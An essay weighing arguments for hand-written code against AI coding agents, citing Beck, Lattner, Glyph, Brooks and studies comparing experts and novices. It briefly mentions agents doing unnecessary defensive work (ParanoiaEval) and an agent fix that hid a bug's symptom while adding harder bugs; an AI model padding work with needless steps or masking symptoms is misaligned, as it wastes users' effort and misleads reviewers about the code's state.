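Programmers defend their craft by arguing that careful human work produces better software, and that it is a satisfying and respected way to work, whatever it produces. Many essays on the subject rely on both reasons. Tests of code quality can help assess the first reason but can't settle the second, because people can value writing code by hand even if a machine does it better.

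### Software that has to last

In *Build to Last*, Howard (2025) argues that lasting software needs people who understand its design and care about it. The essay summarises a conversation with Chris Lattner, whose LLVM compiler tools date from 2000 and now support languages he never designed them for, including Rust and Julia. Lattner attributes LLVM's longevity to a sound architecture and a team that wanted to make the tools technically excellent.

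Lattner also describes a senior engineer who let an agent handle a bug report. The agent's change removed the symptom, but merging it would have replaced one bug with several that were harder to understand. The engineer caught the mistake, but Lattner worries more about a culture in which nobody tries to understand the problem, a worry that resembles Naur's fear of programs outliving the teams that understood them.

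But LLVM is a favourable example. Other carefully designed systems have disappeared, and Gabriel thought Unix spread because its designers put simplicity ahead of completeness. Howard also sells a course and a platform for working this way.

Kent Beck, who developed Extreme Programming, told the Feedforward Member Podcast that he calls AI models genies because they grant wishes. In *Genie Tarpit* (April 2026), he describes their code as a degraded copy of the mediocre code they trained on. He judges software by its features and by how safely people can change it. According to kjetiljd's *staying out of the genie tarpit*, Beck thinks many teams were already getting by with software that mostly worked and was somewhat hard to change, and that agents make it worse on both counts.

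Not all software needs to stay easy to change. In *Earn And Learn*, Beck distinguishes a "Finish Line Game", such as writing a script to convert some data once, from a "Compounding Game", in which each feature earns the money for the next. In the second game, he would spend as much on "futures", the changes a design leaves open, as on features. Without that work, he expects the project to become too complex for the agent to handle.

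The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Code in SlopCodeBench grew more tangled, but the tangling barely predicted failure at the next stage. The limit also rises as models improve, so a project reaches it only if its complexity grows faster. Beck's essay offered no remedy (*Worth Reading* (2026) quotes its line "nobody knows"), but Chapados and colleagues have since kept complexity low by giving agents feedback after each change.

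### Is coding solved?

Studdert (2026), in *What Boris Cherny's "coding is solved" statement means for learners*, reports a much more optimistic view. Cherny, who created Claude Code, said he hadn't written code by hand in 2026 and was submitting dozens of pull requests a day from his phone. His account shows how much one person can produce but doesn't show how good the code is, and his employer sells the tool.

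Luu's case for randomised testing is a better reason for optimism. A well-directed agent that tests heavily might produce more reliable software than most teams do by hand, and on this view the skill that matters is directing the agent.

*Let’s talk about LLMs* replies with an argument from Fred Brooks's *No Silver Bullet*. Brooks thought that the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing its concepts, and that expressing them in code was comparatively easy. If coding takes a share a of all the effort and a tool reduces it to nothing, the work goes faster by a factor of

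1 / (1 − a).

Eliminating coding time would make software development ten times as fast only if coding took 90% of the total time. Brooks's scheduling rule put coding at one-sixth of the time, so development would become at most 1.2 times as fast.

But this limit applies only if the tool leaves the other work unchanged. If an agent also halved the remaining five-sixths, the gain would be 2.4-fold. Brooks's argument is therefore more useful for identifying the skills that agents would have to acquire than for setting a limit on the gain.

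### Craft as an end in itself

*Programming Isn't Special* argues that useful, mundane code can be art and that programmers should resist AI as other artists do, although its title suggests that programming deserves no special reverence. Its author, Glyph, rejects the mystique around art, pointing out that many admired paintings were ordinary paid work. Glyph also rejects the view that a tool is fine if the job is "just functional".

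Part of Glyph's argument is that mundane projects give programmers the practice they need for great work. Glyph also imagines that each project has a 0.1% chance of being great itself, so someone who completes 300 has a 26% chance of at least one great project (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Glyph says that habitually using AI would reduce that chance to zero, which assumes that nobody does great work with it. If AI cut the chance per project to 0.01% but let people complete ten times as many, the expected number of great projects would stay the same.

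The rest of the case is that a programmer who sees code as a form of expression loses something by having an agent write it, however good the result. In October 2026, Beck imagined a gym where people press a button and a machine lifts the weight for them. His essay's title, *Take My Toil, Leave Me My Struggle*, suggests that he would gladly give up the drudgery but not the effort that makes the work worthwhile.

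A company can accept all this and still decline to pay for code written by hand. Beck also offers a reason that doesn't depend on the programmer's enjoyment. According to Maintainable's *Kent L Beck* (2025), he defends tidying as both an economic and a moral responsibility. If programmers owe that duty to whoever inherits the code, they could presumably fulfil it by having an agent tidy it well.

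### Experts and novices with the same agent

If programming skill no longer mattered, novices and experts would get equally good results from the same agent. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students build small web applications by describing them to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The students could try the applications and ask for changes, but never saw the code. They also wrote an essay and took tests of computer science and general reasoning.

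Computer science scores correlated with the quality of the applications at 0.39, and writing scores at 0.29. After adjustment for general reasoning, the computer science correlation fell to 0.28 and remained statistically significant, while the writing correlation fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant (p = 0.066). So knowing how programs work seems to help even people who never read the code. But the published correlations imply that the two scores together explain only about 21% of the variation in quality. All the students had taken an introductory course, so the study compares stronger students with weaker ones, not experts with novices. The grader also judged what the applications did, not how well the agent had written them.

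Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions covers a wider range of people. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without being a programmer. "Verified" success required firm evidence, such as passing tests. The figures are adjusted for the type of task, its estimated value and several other differences.

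| Outcome | Novices | Intermediates to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. Having a programming job mattered less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else.

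These ratings are partly circular because one sign of expertise was what users asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests also creates the evidence that counts as verified success. This objection applies less to the gap in partial success. Neither measure covers whether the code was easy to maintain.

*Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) covers 22,953 agent pull requests by 1,719 GitHub users. It splits the users in half by their average commits per year since opening their accounts. The less active half's pull requests changed 1.47 times as many files, attracted 4.52 times as many review comments and had a 31% lower acceptance rate.

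Commit counts are a poor measure of experience, though, because they can leave out twenty years of private work and include hundreds of commits made by an agent. Very active users may also be more likely to control the projects they change. Their pull requests for routine chores received an average of 0.13 review comments, so at least 87% received none. The code may have been good, or these users may have merged it themselves.

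Experience with AI may matter separately. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a small industrial trial in which only the developer with the most AI experience finished a task with the agent on the second day. The developer with the least AI experience was the most disappointed.

*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites earlier field experiments with 4,867 developers in which an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with the largest gains among the less experienced. These results are compatible with the newer ones, although they seem to conflict. For example, a novice who goes from 10 tasks to 14 gains more than an expert who goes from 20 to 22, but the novice still completes fewer tasks.

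### Stating what is wanted

Thorgeirsson and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing whether people add something by describing a task well. A more direct test would be to give one agent descriptions of the same task by experts and novices, then repeat the experiment with the agent allowed to ask questions. If the gap in results between experts and novices then disappeared, careful wording would no longer matter much.

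For now, skill in explaining and dividing up tasks still matters. In the robotics trial, the developers' main difficulty shifted from the agent's errors to explaining the task. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites a study of 19 developers in which those who divided the work into smaller tasks succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole job. Supplying knowledge that wasn't written down in the project also helped.

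Beck also favours small steps. His rule of thumb is that the trustworthiness of code falls with the square of the size of a change. If the risk of a change of size s is proportional to s², splitting it into four equal changes cuts the total risk to a quarter, since 4 × (s/4)² = s²/4. He gives no measurements to support the rule, and dividing up a task takes effort.

Models are catching up quickly at asking questions, but the simulated client in SWE-Clar already had the answers. Beck said on the podcast that people's understanding of a situation changes, and so does the situation, partly because of what they do. Someone may have to use the first version of a program before they know what the second should do, and asking them questions beforehand can't reveal that.

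### Structure and simplicity

Agents seem better at carrying out design decisions than at making the ones people would make. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on large refactorings from open-source projects, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Agents did well with detailed instructions, but often missed the developers' choice when told only which area to improve. Proposing a plan before changing the code brought them closer to that choice.

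The agents' different choices weren't necessarily worse. To show that human judgement adds something, researchers would have to apply both the human and the agent refactoring to the same project and compare how much effort later changes took. The study also dates from March 2026, before the current models.

Models can already do much of the routine tidying of code. *REFINE* (2026) used a team of AI agents on 450 Java files and substantially reduced the signs of poor design that an automatic checker could find. Results on other quality measures were mixed, and the changes still needed testing and human review because some could alter what the program did.

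A separate question is whether models notice needless work without a checker's rules. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) used a model to judge how much unnecessary defensive work agents had done in runs that passed their tests. Developers with at least five years' professional experience then reviewed a sample of those runs without seeing the model's judgements. If such developers consistently find excess that the model misses, their review still adds something.

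Programmers may also notice needless complexity because it annoys them. Glyph is best known for Deferred, a way of handling operations that finish later. Before Deferred, programmers passed two extra functions with every request to another computer, one for success and one for failure. That worked, but Glyph found it ugly and tedious. Deferred influenced later designs, including the promises JavaScript programmers use today. An agent can write the two functions a thousand times without anyone finding it tedious. Developers could have a tool count the repetition instead, but they would still need to recognise that a better design was possible.

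### Designing tests

Tests can miss important problems, as a rebuilt version of Next.js, a widely used framework for making websites, shows. *Let's talk about LLMs* describes how the internet company Cloudflare had AI agents write the new version, review the changes and respond to the reviews. The public release at first couldn't run the default Next.js application, and it had security faults.

A security disclosure quoted in the post attributes the failure to the order of work: the team chose which features to include and then copied the matching tests. This left out awkward tests that the original developers had added over the years, including one that checks that a security layer fails safely. Someone who knew why those tests existed might have kept them. A rule to copy every test unless someone could justify leaving it out would also have kept them, so this failure alone doesn't show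 that only people can design good tests.

More tests can also make software harder to improve. Lattner warns that AI-written tests may check a detail of the code instead of its purpose. For example, a test might require a function to contact a database exactly twice. If a programmer later combines the two requests, the test fails even though users get the same result faster.

Researchers could measure what people add by planting bugs in several programs and giving an agent the same computing time with and without an experienced tester directing it. Luu's experience suggests the tester would still have helped in mid-2026. The tester's advantage may not last, because developers can train models on scores for the tests the models write, such as FrontierCode's scores.

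### Where adequate is not enough

Deciding how much quality a program needs takes information that usually isn't in the code. A model can count how often people have changed a file, but it can't account for the company's plan to close the product next year unless it has access to that plan. In the abstract for *features vs futures*, a November 2026 talk at QCon SF, Beck defines the value of software as the value of its current features plus the value of being able to change it later, and he describes futures as "invisible (until they aren't)".

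Researchers could use old projects to test how well people and models judge which code is worth improving. They could show both a version from several years ago and ask each to choose ten parts to improve. They could then check the project's later history to see which of those parts developers changed often or had to repair. This would require models that had not seen that history in training.

Experience affects how people check AI-written code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 non-coders, novices and professionals who build software by prompting. The three groups had broadly similar opinions of the code's quality but checked it in different ways. A non-coder can know that AI-written code is sometimes bad but be unable to tell whether a particular program is bad.

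Even if models become better at these decisions, companies may want a person to make the serious ones. If a payroll program underpays employees, they will hold the company responsible, whether a person or a model decided how much to test it.

### Can models learn taste?

Programmers often call the judgement behind such choices "taste". A model can learn a preference that nobody can define if people provide enough examples, so taste may not remain human, although some programmers expect it to. Maintainers have already turned some of their preferences into FrontierCode's criteria, and models are getting better at meeting them. Thillen and colleagues suggest using developers' refactoring choices as a signal for training agents.

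Kent Beck has tried telling a model to write like him. He reports in *Essays by Kent Beck* that this improves small habits such as naming, while explicit constraints influence the larger design. He expects more from running millions of design contests and keeping the practices that win, instead of copying any one expert.

Maintainers disagree with one another, but a model may still be able to learn from them. Suppose they all share an underlying preference in each choice between two designs, and each maintainer's judgement independently matches it 90% of the time. Two maintainers will then agree on 82% of the choices (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that has learned the shared preference perfectly will agree with each maintainer on 90%, so it will predict a maintainer's choices better than another maintainer would.

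The calculation fails if preferences really differ between projects. The maintainers of the transformers library deliberately repeat code that most other maintainers would combine, and a model that had learned only the majority's preferences would get this wrong. The model would have to learn each project's preferences from the project's code, written rules or maintainers.

Training a model on programmers' existing preferences could also discourage it from proposing better ideas. When Glyph invented Deferred, most programmers presumably accepted the older style, so a model scored on agreement with them might have scored lower for proposing Deferred. Beck's design contests could reward such an invention if they scored how easily people or agents made later changes. Each contest would need enough changes for the better design's advantage to show.
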